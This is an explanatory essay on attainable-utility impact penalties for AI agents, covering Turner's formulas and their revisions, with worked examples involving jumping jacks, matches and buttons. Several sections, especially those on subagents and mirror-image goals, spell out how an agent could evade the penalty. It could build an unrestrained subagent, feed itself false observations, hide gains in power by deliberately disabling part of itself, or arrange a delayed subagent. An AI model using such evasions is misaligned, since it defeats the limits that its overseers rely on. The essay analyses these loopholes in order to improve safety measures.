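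The agent also has to see the added part of the state. Donnelly and colleagues trained agents to visit letters on a grid in a fixed order. An agent next to the letter C might earn a reward for stepping onto it or fail the task, depending on which letters it had already visited. Agents that could see a record of their progress learned the task within 1,000 attempts, while those without it did not learn the task reliably. An impact penalty could have the same problem. If a designer included a history-dependent reward among the auxiliary goals but left out the counter, the learned Q-value would mix situations in which the same action is worth quite different amounts.

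### "From the present state" need not mean "ignoring the past"

Suppose again that the robot has done five jumping jacks, now with the counter in place. For the reward equal to the change in f, the null action has a Q-value of 0, because the robot has already received its point and can keep it by staying still. The leap also has a Q-value of 0, while a sixth jumping jack has a Q-value of −1. The penalties are therefore 0 for the leap and 1 for the sixth jumping jack, the same as the whole-history penalties in the table.

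Yet every one of these Q-values adds up rewards from the present step onward and gives the robot no credit for what it earned earlier. In general, the Q-value on the enlarged state is

$$Q\big((s,c),a\big) = W_u(a) - f(c),$$

and f(c), the utility that the robot's present total would have if it stopped there, cancels when the penalty compares a with doing nothing.

This undermines one step in Turner's position. He held that attainable utility should measure how well an agent could start pursuing a goal from its present state, and concluded that the jumping jacks already done should not count. But the present state can include the number done, and if it does, one can measure ability from the present and still penalise the sixth jumping jack.

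His remark about the crippled jumper still holds, because a designer can also put a plain reward for jumping jacks on the list. If the list includes both "0.1 per jumping jack" and "exactly five, ever", and the state includes the counter, the penalty is 0.5 for the leap and 1.1 for the sixth jumping jack. The designer no longer has to impose one rule about the past on every goal, because each goal can depend on as much of the past as it needs to.

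However, somebody has to decide that the count matters to a goal and add a counter to the state. A state normally contains whatever is needed to predict what happens next, and the number of jumping jacks a robot has done may have no bearing on that. Two robots with identical legs and surroundings are in the same state for prediction, even if one has done five jumping jacks and the other none. The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the counter. If the robot kept count in chalk on the gymnasium wall, it could do a sixth jumping jack and wipe off a mark.

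### Why the later formula avoids the dispute

In the 2019 version of AUP, the auxiliary Q-values depend only on the state and the action, not on the history. Every auxiliary goal is additive, so the past cancels out and Shah and Turner have nothing to disagree about. The same applies to what Naiff and Goel call value-difference measures, a wider family that includes relative reachability and compares state values for a set of reward functions.

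The formula achieves this by restricting the goals. Unless the state already records the relevant facts, it leaves out goals that depend on exact counts, thresholds or the order of events, and goals such as never having broken a promise. The randomly drawn goals in the experiments of Turner and colleagues were even narrower. Each assigned a number between 0 and 1 to every state of a grid world, so a goal such as "exactly five" could not come up. The agent also could not observe how many steps had passed, which excluded goals with a deadline.

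Enlarging the state would bring these goals back, but the state could become very large. If each of thirty auxiliary goals had its own seven-state machine, the agent's overall score would depend on all thirty at once, and the machines alone could have 7³⁰ combinations of internal states, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Goals that track the same event can share a counter, which greatly reduces this number. But the designer then has to know which past events matter, and an impact penalty was attractive because nobody would need to list everything that matters.

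Drawing random rewards on the enlarged state would avoid that work, but it would make the penalty stricter in an odd way. A counter that has moved from two to three never returns to two, so the robot can no longer get any reward available only at a count of two. It would then tend to incur a penalty for each of its first six jumping jacks, even though its legs, the parcel and the gymnasium had not changed.

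## Actions that use up the ability they exercise

Suppose the robot on the stage has one match and strikes it. The robot has shown that it can light a match, but it can never do so again. Spending savings and firing a single-use device are similar.

For additive goals, rewards from before the present cancel because they are the same whether the agent acts or waits. But the robot gets the reward for striking the match only if it strikes it, so the penalty depends on whether the measured period includes that reward.

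### Loss, success or both?

One can call the strike a loss of ability, because the robot could have lit a stove, a lamp or a fuse beforehand and now can't light any of them. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Turner, described Turner's research as analysing AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve, and the strike has reduced that range. Turner's 2018 proposal also treats spent resources as an opportunity cost. It even sets the scale for all its penalties by the penalty for a small act of consumption, in which the agent uses a device that spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip.

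Using up an ability can also count as a success. A match contributes nothing to the goal of striking matches unless someone strikes it, just as money buys nothing until someone spends it. If the designers wanted one lit match, striking it achieves their goal. A penalty for using things up also gives an agent a reason to hoard them, so a robot with only one match might leave the stove unlit.

Both descriptions are correct, since the robot has gained a reward and lost an ability. For an impact penalty, the lost ability is usually what matters. The agent's reward function already gives it credit for succeeding at its task, and nobody asked it to succeed at the auxiliary goals. The designers want it to keep the ability to achieve them in case they have to correct its task later. But if an auxiliary goal turns out to be what they wanted, the strike has done some good, and a penalty that counts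 only the loss is too harsh.

### One match and many

The Q-value counts both the gain and the loss. If s′ is the state after the action and s″ the state after the null action, the difference between their Q-values is

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\varnothing) = \big[R(s,a)-R(s,\varnothing)\big] + \gamma\big[V(s')-V(s'')\big].$$

The first bracket is the reward gained by acting now, and the second is the change in what the agent can achieve afterwards. When an action uses up the ability it exercises, the two brackets have opposite signs and can nearly cancel.

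In this illustration, which doesn't come from Turner's work, a robot gets a reward of 1 for each match it strikes. It can strike one match per step and has a discount factor of 0.9. With one match, striking has a Q-value of 1 and waiting has a Q-value of 0.9, because the robot can still strike the match one step later. With unlimited matches, striking has a Q-value of 10 and waiting has a Q-value of 9.

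| Matches left | Q-value of striking | Q-value of waiting | Difference | Difference ÷ Q-value of waiting | Drop in state value after the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.71 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.86 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |

The unscaled difference ranks the actions in the wrong order. Striking the last match gets a penalty of 0.1, while striking one from an unlimited supply gets a penalty of 1, even though the robot loses no ability by doing so. Dividing by the Q-value of waiting, as Turner and colleagues do, gives 0.11 in every row, so the scaled penalty doesn't depend on how many matches are left. The last column, which compares only what the robot can do after the action, gives 1 for the last match and 0 for a match from an unlimited supply.

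The 0.11 comes entirely from discounting. For this goal, striking at once is the best action, so its Q-value equals the state value V. Waiting delays everything by one step, so it is worth γV. The scaled difference is therefore (1 − γ)/γ, whatever V is. At the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used by default, the difference is only 0.004.

Adding a second auxiliary goal can make the penalty reflect the loss. Suppose this goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the robot begins with an unburnt match. For this goal, striking the last match has a Q-value of 1 and waiting has a Q-value of 10. With both goals on the list, the scaled penalty is 0.83 for striking the last match and 0.05 for striking one from an unlimited supply. The random auxiliary goals of Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, and some of them would reward states with an unburnt match. If their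 list of goals were long enough, the one-step formula would therefore probably penalise the loss, though not through the goal of striking matches.

### When the measurement starts

Turner's 2018 proposal has an immediate penalty, which is scored from one step after the action, and a long-term penalty, which is scored from the end of the plan, so neither includes the reward for the action itself. For the goal "strike a match at some point", both penalties are 1 if the robot strikes its last match and 0 if it has an unlimited supply.

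The immediate and long-term penalties can differ if the supply recovers. Suppose a caretaker will bring plenty of matches in three steps, the robot's plan lasts five steps, and the goal gives a reward of 0.1 for each strike over the next ten steps. If the robot strikes its only match now, it loses one strike it could have made before the delivery, so the immediate penalty is 0.1. By the end of the plan it has as many matches as it needs either way, so the long-term penalty is 0. Using the larger penalty therefore penalises the temporary shortage.

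Measuring from after the action also brings back the dispute between Shah and Turner, this time for an additive goal. Without discounting, the from-now value just after the robot strikes its last match is 0, compared with 1 if it had waited. The whole-history value is 1 either way, because it includes the strike already made. The two ways of counting give different results because only one side of the comparison has the strike in its past.

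Turner and colleagues used both starting points in their experiments. One agent learned from the one-step formula, which includes the present reward. Their planning agents simulated taking an action and then doing nothing until the ninth step, and compared the auxiliary Q-values at that point. By then, a match struck on the first step is in the past, so these agents would count its loss at about full value.

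Finishing a task can use up all of an agent's abilities at once. In most of the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and the episode then ended. It could earn nothing more for any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equalled the total they divided it by, whichever random goals they had drawn. The result was a penalty of 1, which they multiplied by λ. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at their default setting, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. The penalty was this large only because the episode ended at the square, not because the designers had lost anything.

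### Turner's revisions of 2020

In 2020 Turner considered how a very capable agent might get around the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches it and, whenever it starts to pursue survival, limits its ability to survive to the original level. The agent could then become far better at its own goal R without changing its measured ability to survive. Turner's remedy was to make R the auxiliary goal, because any gain in the agent's ability to achieve R would then count towards the penalty.

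He then left the reward for the present action out of the comparison, because he wanted to penalise only gains in power. The old formula penalised the agent for all the extra reward it earned compared with doing nothing. After this change, the agent could collect any amount of immediate reward without penalty, provided its future prospects stayed the same.

Turner next changed the divisor from the Q-value of doing nothing, Q(s,∅), to what the agent would lose through one idle step, V(s) − Q(s,∅). The old divisor grows as an agent becomes more capable, which makes the scaled penalty smaller just when the agent is more dangerous. The new divisor also strengthens the one-step formula's weak penalty for preventing a shutdown that is still some steps away, because the small difference is now divided by a similarly small number.

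Finally, he stopped penalising losses. A cautious agent often has to do less well at R than it could, and he saw no reason to penalise it for that. The result was

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The match example shows what each change does when striking matches is the robot's own goal.

| Version of the penalty | Last match | One of an unlimited supply |
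|---|---|---|
| Own goal, present reward included | 0.11λ | 0.11λ |
| Present reward left out | 1.11λ | 0 |
| New divisor | 10λ | 0 |
| Only gains penalised | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the present reward separates the two cases, but it also discourages the robot from doing its job. In the second version, a robot with λ above 0.9 would keep its last match for ever, and in the third the threshold falls to 0.1. The final version removes this problem, and Turner noted that it no longer penalises an agent for using up a one-off opportunity for reward.

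So the loss that Turner's 2018 penalty would have counted in full is now not penalised at all. The change reflects a different aim. By 2020 Turner conjectured that catastrophes come from agents seeking power, and an agent that has just used up its means of pursuing R has not gained power.

He tried the final formula in the grid world with the off-switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the one-step formula had allowed this for any λ up to 1. Finishing the level no longer incurred a penalty. The penalty on the steps towards the goal restrained the agent.

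### Objections to the revised penalty

Harmless preparation incurs the same penalty. Suppose the robot's only match is in a closed box that takes one step to open. Opening it raises the state value from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1, and the divisor is 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so the penalty is about 1.11λ. In general, if the best action earns no immediate reward, the penalty is λ/γ, however small the gain. Lighting the match is worthwhile if λ is below 0.81 with one step of preparation, or below about 0.13 with five.

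A reader illustrated this problem with an agent that makes paperclips. At first it can only move its arm towards the wire, which earns no reward but improves its prospects of earning some later. Turner pointed out that the agent maximises reward over time and may accept a penalty now for a reward later. But he agreed that the formula penalises an agent for moving towards its objective, and he called this weird. He had wanted the agent to use its existing resources without acquiring more, and the formula didn't fully capture that. He later thought that penalising the average gain across many goals gave more sensible incentives than penalising the gain for the agent's own goal.

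Another commenter noticed that the new divisor lowers the penalty for gains in ability whenever a large reward is available. Suppose the robot, standing by the closed box, could also collect a prize worth 5, but only at this step. Idling would now lose it 5 in reward, so the penalty for opening the box falls from 1.11λ to 0.02λ. The commenter worried that an agent might arrange such moments to gain power with little penalty, even if this reduced its total reward. Turner thought that limiting the size of rewards would probably contain the problem.

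The revised formula also loses the protection against side effects that first made the penalty attractive. In the earlier example, once the robot has leapt off the stage with the parcel, it can earn nothing more for its own goal, so its state value has fallen and the penalty is 0. The first pull on the rope leaves the state value at 1, the same as waiting, so using the rope incurs no penalty either, and the robot leaps whatever λ is. One critic objected that this version cannot avoid side effects even in principle, and the example supports the objection. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had made the related point that leaving out the present reward is safe only if it is safe for the agent to take whatever reward it can get in a single step. A single-use device that earns its whole reward when it fires, and does its damage at the same moment, would incur no penalty.

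Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could hide a gain by deliberately wasting some of its ability. Suppose it is building a second machine to pursue R. It programs the machine to hold the agent still for one turn before starting on R if construction finishes on time, but to start on R immediately if construction finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same expected value, so no step of the construction registers as a gain. Once the machine is running, the agent can stay idle, which never incurs a penalty, while the machine pursues R without restraint. Turner basically agreed that the penalty fails if an agent can restrict its own future actions like this, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution.

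## Where ability measured from the present misreports capability

Someone who accepts Turner's answer about the crippled jumper, and agrees that only the future should count, can still object to measuring attainable utility from the present. The agent's past may hold the only evidence about its present situation, which a utility function that scores only later observations can't use. The power to achieve a goal may also have moved outside the agent, for example into a machine it has built.

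### The swapped Go opponent

The Go example from the 2018 discussion illustrates the first of these faults. An agent is playing Go online, and its goal is to beat a friend called Rohin. At the start of the game, it uses one action to replace Rohin with GNU Go, a simple Go program. The swap is irreversible, so the agent can no longer beat Rohin in this game, although the screen still shows his name.

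Utility functions in Turner's 2018 proposal apply only to actions and observations, so "beat Rohin" has to be written as something like "1 if the screens show a legal game that I win, 0 otherwise". Screens from a game against the program can satisfy this just as well as those from a game against Rohin. The participant who gave the example concluded that the penalty would not reflect any change in the agent's ability to achieve the goal.

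The from-now value can even rise when the agent's real ability falls. Suppose the agent would beat Rohin 30% of the time and GNU Go 90% of the time. Replacing Rohin with GNU Go raises the from-now value from 0.3 to 0.9, because the agent now expects a weaker opponent, but its real chance of beating Rohin falls from 0.3 to 0. Turner's penalty counts gains as well as losses, so the swap would still incur a penalty of 0.6, but for the apparent gain rather than the real loss. A penalty on losses alone would be 0. If GNU Go were exactly as strong as Rohin, both penalties would be 0.

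Turner replied that the utility function in the example doesn't check who is playing, even when there has been no swap. If a high score required such a check, the from-now value would be lower with the swap, as it should be. For instance, the goal could require Rohin to confirm the result by telephone after the game. Assuming that Rohin always answers and tells the truth, the from-now value would then be 0.3 without the swap and 0 with it.

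The participant answered that the swap can make the check unreliable. If the utility function looks for Rohin's name on the screen, the name is good evidence of who is playing only until the agent swaps the players. After that, the screen looks the same but the name no longer shows who is playing. The telephone check has a similar weakness, since an agent that can reroute a game may also be able to reroute a call. It also adds a condition to the goal, so if Rohin's telephone breaks, the from-now value falls to 0 even though the agent can beat him as easily as before.

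Turner then said that part of the problem was a separate error in which the calculation of attainable utility left out the last step of the agent's plan. He expected to correct this soon, along with the Go example. The correction helps if the swap is the last step, because the scored period then includes the swap, and a utility function can give 0 to any period that includes it. But if the agent makes the swap first and continues its plan for ten more steps, the swap falls before the period scored by the long-term penalty, which starts at the end of the plan.

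### Evidence and credit

This can happen without deception. Suppose the robot in the gymnasium drops its parcel, which contains a glass bowl, and hears the glass break, but the box still looks perfect. If the goal is to deliver an intact bowl and the utility function scores only later pictures of the box, the accident doesn't change the from-now value. Turner's reply works well here. The utility function could require the robot to open the box on arrival, and since nobody has tampered with the contents, the robot would find broken glass. His reply is much weaker when the agent's own action has corrupted the check, which is the most important case for a safety measure to handle.

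The sound of breaking glass is evidence about what the robot can still do, unlike the five jumping jacks for which Shah wanted the agent to keep credit. One can use such evidence without giving credit for past achievements. Let s be the situation just after the action, including facts the agent can't see, and let v score what happens in the world from then on. If π is a policy the agent might follow, a measure that does this is

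$$B_v(h_{<t}a_t) = \max_{\pi}\sum_s P(s\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(\text{future})\mid s,\pi\big].$$

The probability of each situation depends on the full history, but v applies only to the future. For the goal of beating Rohin in the present game, B is 0.3 if the agent leaves the game alone and 0 after the swap, so the penalty is 0.3. Games the agent won against Rohin last week add nothing to B.

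The 2019 state-based formula already works like this when the agent observes the whole state. The state then includes who is playing, so a reward for beating Rohin can depend on it. The problem returns when part of the state is hidden, as it nearly always is outside a grid world.

Measuring ability from beliefs has a drawback, because v has to refer to things in the agent's model of the world, and some of these may not exist. A commenter on Turner's later work gave the example of people who believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. If their ability is measured by their own expectations, it rises whenever they find a way to convince themselves that ghosts are happy, and it isn't clear what their ability would be if it were measured by what is true. Turner added a case in which a clever AI sees that a driver is about to go over a cliff. If the driver keeps thinking, he will notice,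 and his estimate of what he can achieve will drop, so an AI trying to protect that estimate would distract him. These examples concern human beliefs, but an agent that measures its own ability from its own beliefs also depends on those beliefs being accurate. Turner's observation-based functions avoid the question of what exists by referring only to the agent's inputs and outputs.

### Armstrong's mirror-image goals

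Stuart Armstrong made a related argument in 2018, and the participant in the Go discussion thought it was essentially the same as his own. Armstrong called the problem wireheading, which is when an agent tampers with its own inputs instead of changing the world as its designers intended.

He imagined an agent with three relevant actions. The first is the null action. The second, called the twin, has exactly the same effects under a different name. The third builds a subagent, a second agent that works on behalf of the first. The subagent feeds the original agent exactly the observations it would have received if it had done nothing, and otherwise pursues the original agent's goal without restraint. For example, the subagent could transform the planet while the original agent's camera kept showing an empty room.

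If scoring starts after the first step, building the subagent incurs no penalty. Whatever the agent does, every later observation is the same as it would have been without the subagent, so every utility function has the same attainable utility in both cases.

Armstrong's argument also covers utility functions that score the first step. Any utility function u has a mirror image, made by exchanging "built the subagent" and "used the twin" wherever they occur as the first action. Building the subagent changes the attainable utility of u by the same amount as using the twin changes that of the mirror image. Turner's 2018 penalty sums over all computable utility functions and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A function and its mirror image have descriptions of about the same length, so they get about the same weight. The two actions therefore get about the same total penalty,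 although one has almost no effect and the other could have a very large one.

The commenter's correction, u(h_{1:t+m}), would let the utility functions score the whole history, but that is not enough. For every function that scores the first action as evidence of a disaster, the set contains another that scores the harmless twin that way. Someone has to choose functions that score the evidence correctly. Armstrong recognised this problem. The agent's main goal could be its best guess about the number of paperclips in the world, which would properly account for the subagent. The auxiliary goals could also be guesses about the world, but then the designer would again have to select the world's important features, as in Armstrong's earlier approach, which used a list of features such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

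Turner answered that his proposal already excluded such schemes through a rule called intent verification, which requires every action in a plan to make the agent better at maximising its own goal than doing nothing would. Any action that fails this test gets a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the highest possible utility, so the agent never takes it. Turner argued that setting up a subagent to falsify observations would involve many steps that fail the test.

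Armstrong doubted that the rule could tell this scheme from an honest attempt to have little impact. An agent that deliberately makes only one paperclip also takes steps that are bad for making paperclips. For example, the paperclip machine might ask the agent to confirm that it doesn't want any more, and the agent has to say yes. Turner pointed out that the rule compares each step with doing nothing rather than with the best possible step, and making one paperclip is better than making none. But a modest plan divided finely enough does contain steps that reduce the number of paperclips, such as confirming the order for only one. Turner accepted that how many low-impact plans the rule would allow was an open question.

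Another commenter found that the rule could also make an agent procrastinate. In a fully predictable world where the plan will work just as well later, starting now is no better than waiting, so the first step fails the rule's test until the last moment when the plan can still succeed. Turner agreed but expected such situations to be rare.

Armstrong also described a case in which the measure exaggerates a change. Suppose a device between the agent and the world scrambles the agent's actions by a rule the agent knows. The agent can still do everything it could do before, by choosing the action that the device will turn into the one it wants. Yet switching the device on may get a large penalty, because the calculation has the agent take the null action for several steps, and the device turns those null actions into other actions. Turner replied that the device does interfere with the null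 action as programmed, and that a device which scrambled only the other actions would get almost no penalty. Armstrong accepted the point, and thought that overestimating the impact of a harmless action would rarely lead to bad behaviour, except perhaps under blackmail.

### When another machine has the power

In 2020 Armstrong described a subagent that doesn't need to falsify any observations. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot in a grid world earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary goal is for any robot to reach a red button, which is eight moves from the robot's starting position. The quickest route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so it would increase the robot's ability to reach the red button. If the penalty is large enough, the robot takes a long detour.

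The robot can avoid the detour by building a subagent and sending it along the quick route. With γ at 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, as long as the robot stays at its starting point. When the subagent is one move from the button, it could reach the button for a value of 0.9. But the robot's attainable utility is still 0.43, because it is defined by what would happen if the robot, rather than the subagent, started pursuing the button.

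This works only if the robot gives up some control by programming the subagent to ignore orders like "go south!" If the subagent would obey, shouting the order would be the best way for the robot to get the red button pressed, and the subagent's position would count towards the robot's own ability.

*Appendix*, an earlier post by Armstrong, gives an example with higher stakes. Any robot that reaches one of several glowing squares gains the permanent ability to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so the penalty discourages it from getting closer to a glowing square. The robot stays two moves away and builds a subagent, which walks to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The robot is still two moves from a glowing square, and its attainable utility has not changed.

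The subagent also has to avoid helping the robot pursue the auxiliary goal. In Armstrong's solution, if the robot starts pursuing the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the robot's prospects at their original level. Otherwise the subagent is much freer to act. The robot never actually pursues the red button, so the subagent has to behave this way only in the hypothetical case that the formula evaluates.

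One reader suspected this was circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on the robot's best route to the red button, and that route depends on how the subagent behaves. Armstrong answered that the subagent could follow a simpler rule, such as getting out of the way whenever the robot moves towards the button. The robot could arrange the signal in advance, and the subagent wouldn't have to work out the best route.

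The penalty may still restrict the subagent a little. If the subagent were about to step on the red button, the robot could get the auxiliary reward by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise towards 1. Armstrong concluded that a rule against having the power to do something had become a weaker rule against actually doing it. Even this weaker rule disappears if the penalty compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, because a robot that stays idle then receives no further penalty, whatever the subagent does.

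### Comparing this with the crippled jumper

When the jumper in Turner's example cripples himself, his attainable utility falls, and so does the total jumping that anyone can do on his behalf. Once there is a subagent, the two need not fall together.

Suppose the gymnasium robot has five steps left, and the auxiliary goal gives 0.1 for every jumping jack that any machine does in that time. A machine that obeys the robot will do jumping jacks when told to, but one that ignores the robot won't do any. For simplicity, building a machine takes no time. The table shows the robot's attainable utility and the joint ability of the robot and the machine, which is what they could achieve if both pursued the goal.

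| What the robot does | Robot's attainable utility | Joint ability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Breaks its legs | 0 | 0 |
| Gives its legs to a machine that obeys it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives its legs to a machine that ignores it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keeps its legs and builds a machine with legs that ignores it | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Armstrong discusses the case of the donated legs. If the robot gives its legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, so the penalty for lost ability applies, just as it does when an agent cripples itself. If the subagent takes orders, the robot can still have the button reached, so the penalty doesn't apply. In the last row of the table, the total power in the room has doubled but the from-now value is unchanged.

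One can see why by writing both quantities as maxima. Let π_A be the robot's policy and π_S the subagent's policy, and let σ(π_A) be the policy that the subagent's program gives it when the robot follows π_A. If v is the expected utility for the auxiliary goal, then

$$\text{attainable utility} = \max_{\pi_A} v\big(\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_A,\pi_S} v(\pi_A,\pi_S) = \text{joint ability}.$$

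The joint ability can't be lower than the robot's attainable utility, because the second maximum includes every combination that the first one does. A penalty that keeps the robot's attainable utility from falling therefore also keeps the joint ability from falling below that level, but a penalty that keeps the robot's attainable utility from rising doesn't limit the joint ability. This matches Armstrong's finding that, when the penalty compares against a world in which the agent never acted, a subagent lets the agent become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow but doesn't let it become weaker. He thought this was a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability was only meant to preserve it.

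An agent can use the same loophole without building anything, by deliberately disabling part of itself. In the first grid world, the robot could disable its ability to turn while walking and then go straight past the red button to the blue one. It gets closer to the red button but can't turn towards it, so its attainable utility for that goal doesn't rise. In Turner's example, the agent gains nothing from injuring itself, and the from-now value correctly records a loss. Here the robot gives up an ability it doesn't need for its task and uses the recorded loss to cancel a gain.

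Armstrong's most extreme case is an agent that builds a powerful machine around itself. The machine has the same main goal and promises to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise. It is in effect the original agent with fewer restrictions, but the penalty still measures the ability of the powerless agent inside it.

### Attempts at repair

The obvious fix is to add the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty, but the designer then has to define what counts as a subagent. Armstrong points out that the robot could push a boulder past the red button instead of sending a machine. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. A machine with fixed programming can't turn south either, and it is hard to define a difference between the two that a formula could use. The joint ability in the table is easy to calculate only because the example specifies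 which machine belongs with the robot.

Counting past achievements wouldn't help either, because they cancel out for an additive goal like this one. Better evidence about the present doesn't solve the problem, because the robot already knows exactly what it has built. Its attainable utility correctly measures what it could achieve by changing its own behaviour, but the penalty should be based on how much power its actions have created.

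One commenter traced the loophole to the comparison with doing nothing, and considered removing the Q-value of the null action from the formula. But the agent would then have an incentive to stop any human from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal, since the formula doesn't distinguish a helpful human from a subagent. The commenter compared this to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which people do using complicated rules that depend on his age and much else. The commenter expected impact measures for complex environments to need similar detail about the particular environment.

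Turner disagreed, because he thought that responsibility was a distraction and that there was already evidence of simple measures working in complex environments. That evidence is relevant to this loophole only if the tested agents could have built and programmed other agents. Turner also noted that Armstrong's example implicitly gives the robot more actions than a normal grid world does, since the robot can program arbitrary behaviour into a machine and make requests of it. The loophole may therefore be serious for the advanced agents that the penalty was meant to restrain, even if it is harmless for the simple agents that researchers have tested.

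A larger set of auxiliary goals makes the trick harder, because a second capable machine would improve the prospects of many goals and the robot would have to cancel all of these improvements. Armstrong conceded that the constraints multiply, but he had found ways to satisfy them in simple cases, and a powerful agent might do much better. The robot only has to bring the penalty below what it would incur by doing the job itself. A designer can therefore rely on the number of goals only if the agent is too weak to find such a solution.

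Turner's remedy of using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal removes some of these tricks, but Armstrong's delayed subagent defeats that version too. In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power the main open challenge in impact measurement. He was hopeful about closing it because he saw it as a flaw in the formula's design. He thought it should be possible to define an agent's own power cleanly without first solving the much harder problem of specifying human values. He compared the problem to a simple form of wireheading, in which designers keep patching an agent that maximises its sensory reward when they could instead have it judge future outcomes by its present utility function.

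## Carrying earlier penalties forward

Each penalty discussed so far concerns a single action, but small changes from many actions can add up to a large one. A designer who wants to limit the total has to decide whether earlier penalties should affect the agent's next choice. They do in Turner's 2018 proposal, which keeps a running total of past penalties even though it ignores past achievements when it measures ability.

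### The impact budget

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the limit is a number of small standard impacts. One unit of impact is the penalty for using the device that makes a single paperclip, and the designer chooses a whole number N as the budget. If u is the agent's own goal, the agent scores a plan by

$$u'(\text{plan}) = u(h) - \sum_k \frac{\text{Penalty}_k}{N\cdot \text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

Using the entire budget therefore reduces a plan's utility by 1, the most the goal can be worth. In one of Turner's examples, a robot gets a utility of 1 if a square has paint on it, and knocking over a paint bucket has a penalty of 0.25. With N at 1 and the unit at 0.5, knocking over the bucket uses half the budget. The robot still gains 0.5 overall, so it knocks the bucket over. With N at 2, the same action would use only a quarter of the budget.

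An agent could give itself a larger budget by making the unit larger. To prevent this, Turner gave a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. Shah pointed out that this would probably rule out about half of all actions, since almost every action will slightly raise or lower the estimate. Turner accepted this as a good objection.

### The broken button

The agent uses the score u′ only to compare plans that start now, so the score leaves out penalties for earlier actions. Turner's example is a button that the agent expects to give a utility of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.1 per press. Suppose the button can give this utility only once, and the agent is sure that the next press will work, but the button is broken.

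The robot would never choose a plan with more than five presses, because six would incur a penalty of 0.6, which is more than the button is worth. But it can still press more than five times by planning one press at a time. When a press fails, the robot makes a new plan that no longer includes it, so the new plan is worth 0.4, just like the last one. After a hundred failures the penalties add up to 10, ten times the most that any goal can be worth, and the robot still presses again. It stops only if its model changes enough for it to expect failure.

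Turner's repair, under the heading "Penalty Permanence", adds up the penalties so far, scaled in the same way, and calls the total PastImpacts:

$$u''(\text{plan}) = \begin{cases} u(h) & \text{if every action in the plan is } \varnothing,\\ u'(\text{plan}) - \text{PastImpacts} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Doing nothing is worth 0 in this example, so the robot presses whenever the value of pressing is above 0.

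| Press | Penalties so far | Value of pressing, without the repair | Value of pressing, with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fifth | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sixth | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

With the repair, the fifth press is as good as doing nothing and the sixth is worse. The robot therefore presses at most five times, even if it is still convinced that the button works. It can't avoid the earlier penalties by waiting a step before it presses, because only a plan with no presses counts as pure inaction.

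### Why the past penalties are not a sunk cost

A sunk cost is one that a person has already incurred and can't recover. The usual advice is to ignore sunk costs, because no later choice changes them. It may therefore look like a mistake for the agent to count old penalties.

Let P be the total of past penalties, g the utility that further action would add, and c the penalty for that action. If the agent subtracted P from every plan, including the plan to do nothing, P would cancel and the agent would act whenever g is greater than c. This is the same cancellation that removes past rewards from the penalty for an additive goal. But Turner's repair doesn't subtract P from the plan to do nothing. The agent therefore acts only if

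$$g > c + P.$$

The agent can avoid P by stopping, so P is not a sunk cost. P also encourages the agent to stop, whereas the sunk-cost fallacy leads people to continue a project because they have already spent so much on it. P is more like a limit set by a gambler who decides in advance to lose no more than £5. Each bet may look good when he makes it, but the limit protects him if he has misjudged the bets.

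The repair also limits total impact. Because g is at most 1, the agent never takes an action it expects to bring its total scaled penalty above 1, which corresponds to N units. In practice it often stops sooner. For example, the robot at the button stops at 0.5 because it has only 0.5 to gain.

The agent might reach its limit halfway through a job, and stopping there could do harm. The long-term penalty partly accounts for this because it measures each action assuming the agent does nothing afterwards. Turner argues for the same reason that switching the agent off partway through a plan should not cause more impact than the budget allows.

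A limit of this kind lets designers know in advance how much impact an agent can have, at least as the penalty measures it. Turner planned to start with a small N and raise it slowly until the agent became useful. He conceded that greedy people could abuse this. By 2021 he was more pessimistic. He told Filan that even if designers could reliably control the amount of impact, competition would push firms to allow a little more. With many firms deciding independently, he expected at least one to allow too much.

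### Remembering penalties while ignoring achievements

The 2018 proposal seems at first to treat the past inconsistently, because five completed jumping jacks don't count towards the agent's ability but five failed presses do count against its next press.

The best defence of using both calculations is that they measure different things. Attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve from now on, while the running total records how much of its budget it has used. They are consistent, just as a car's speedometer can ignore the distance travelled while its mileometer records it.

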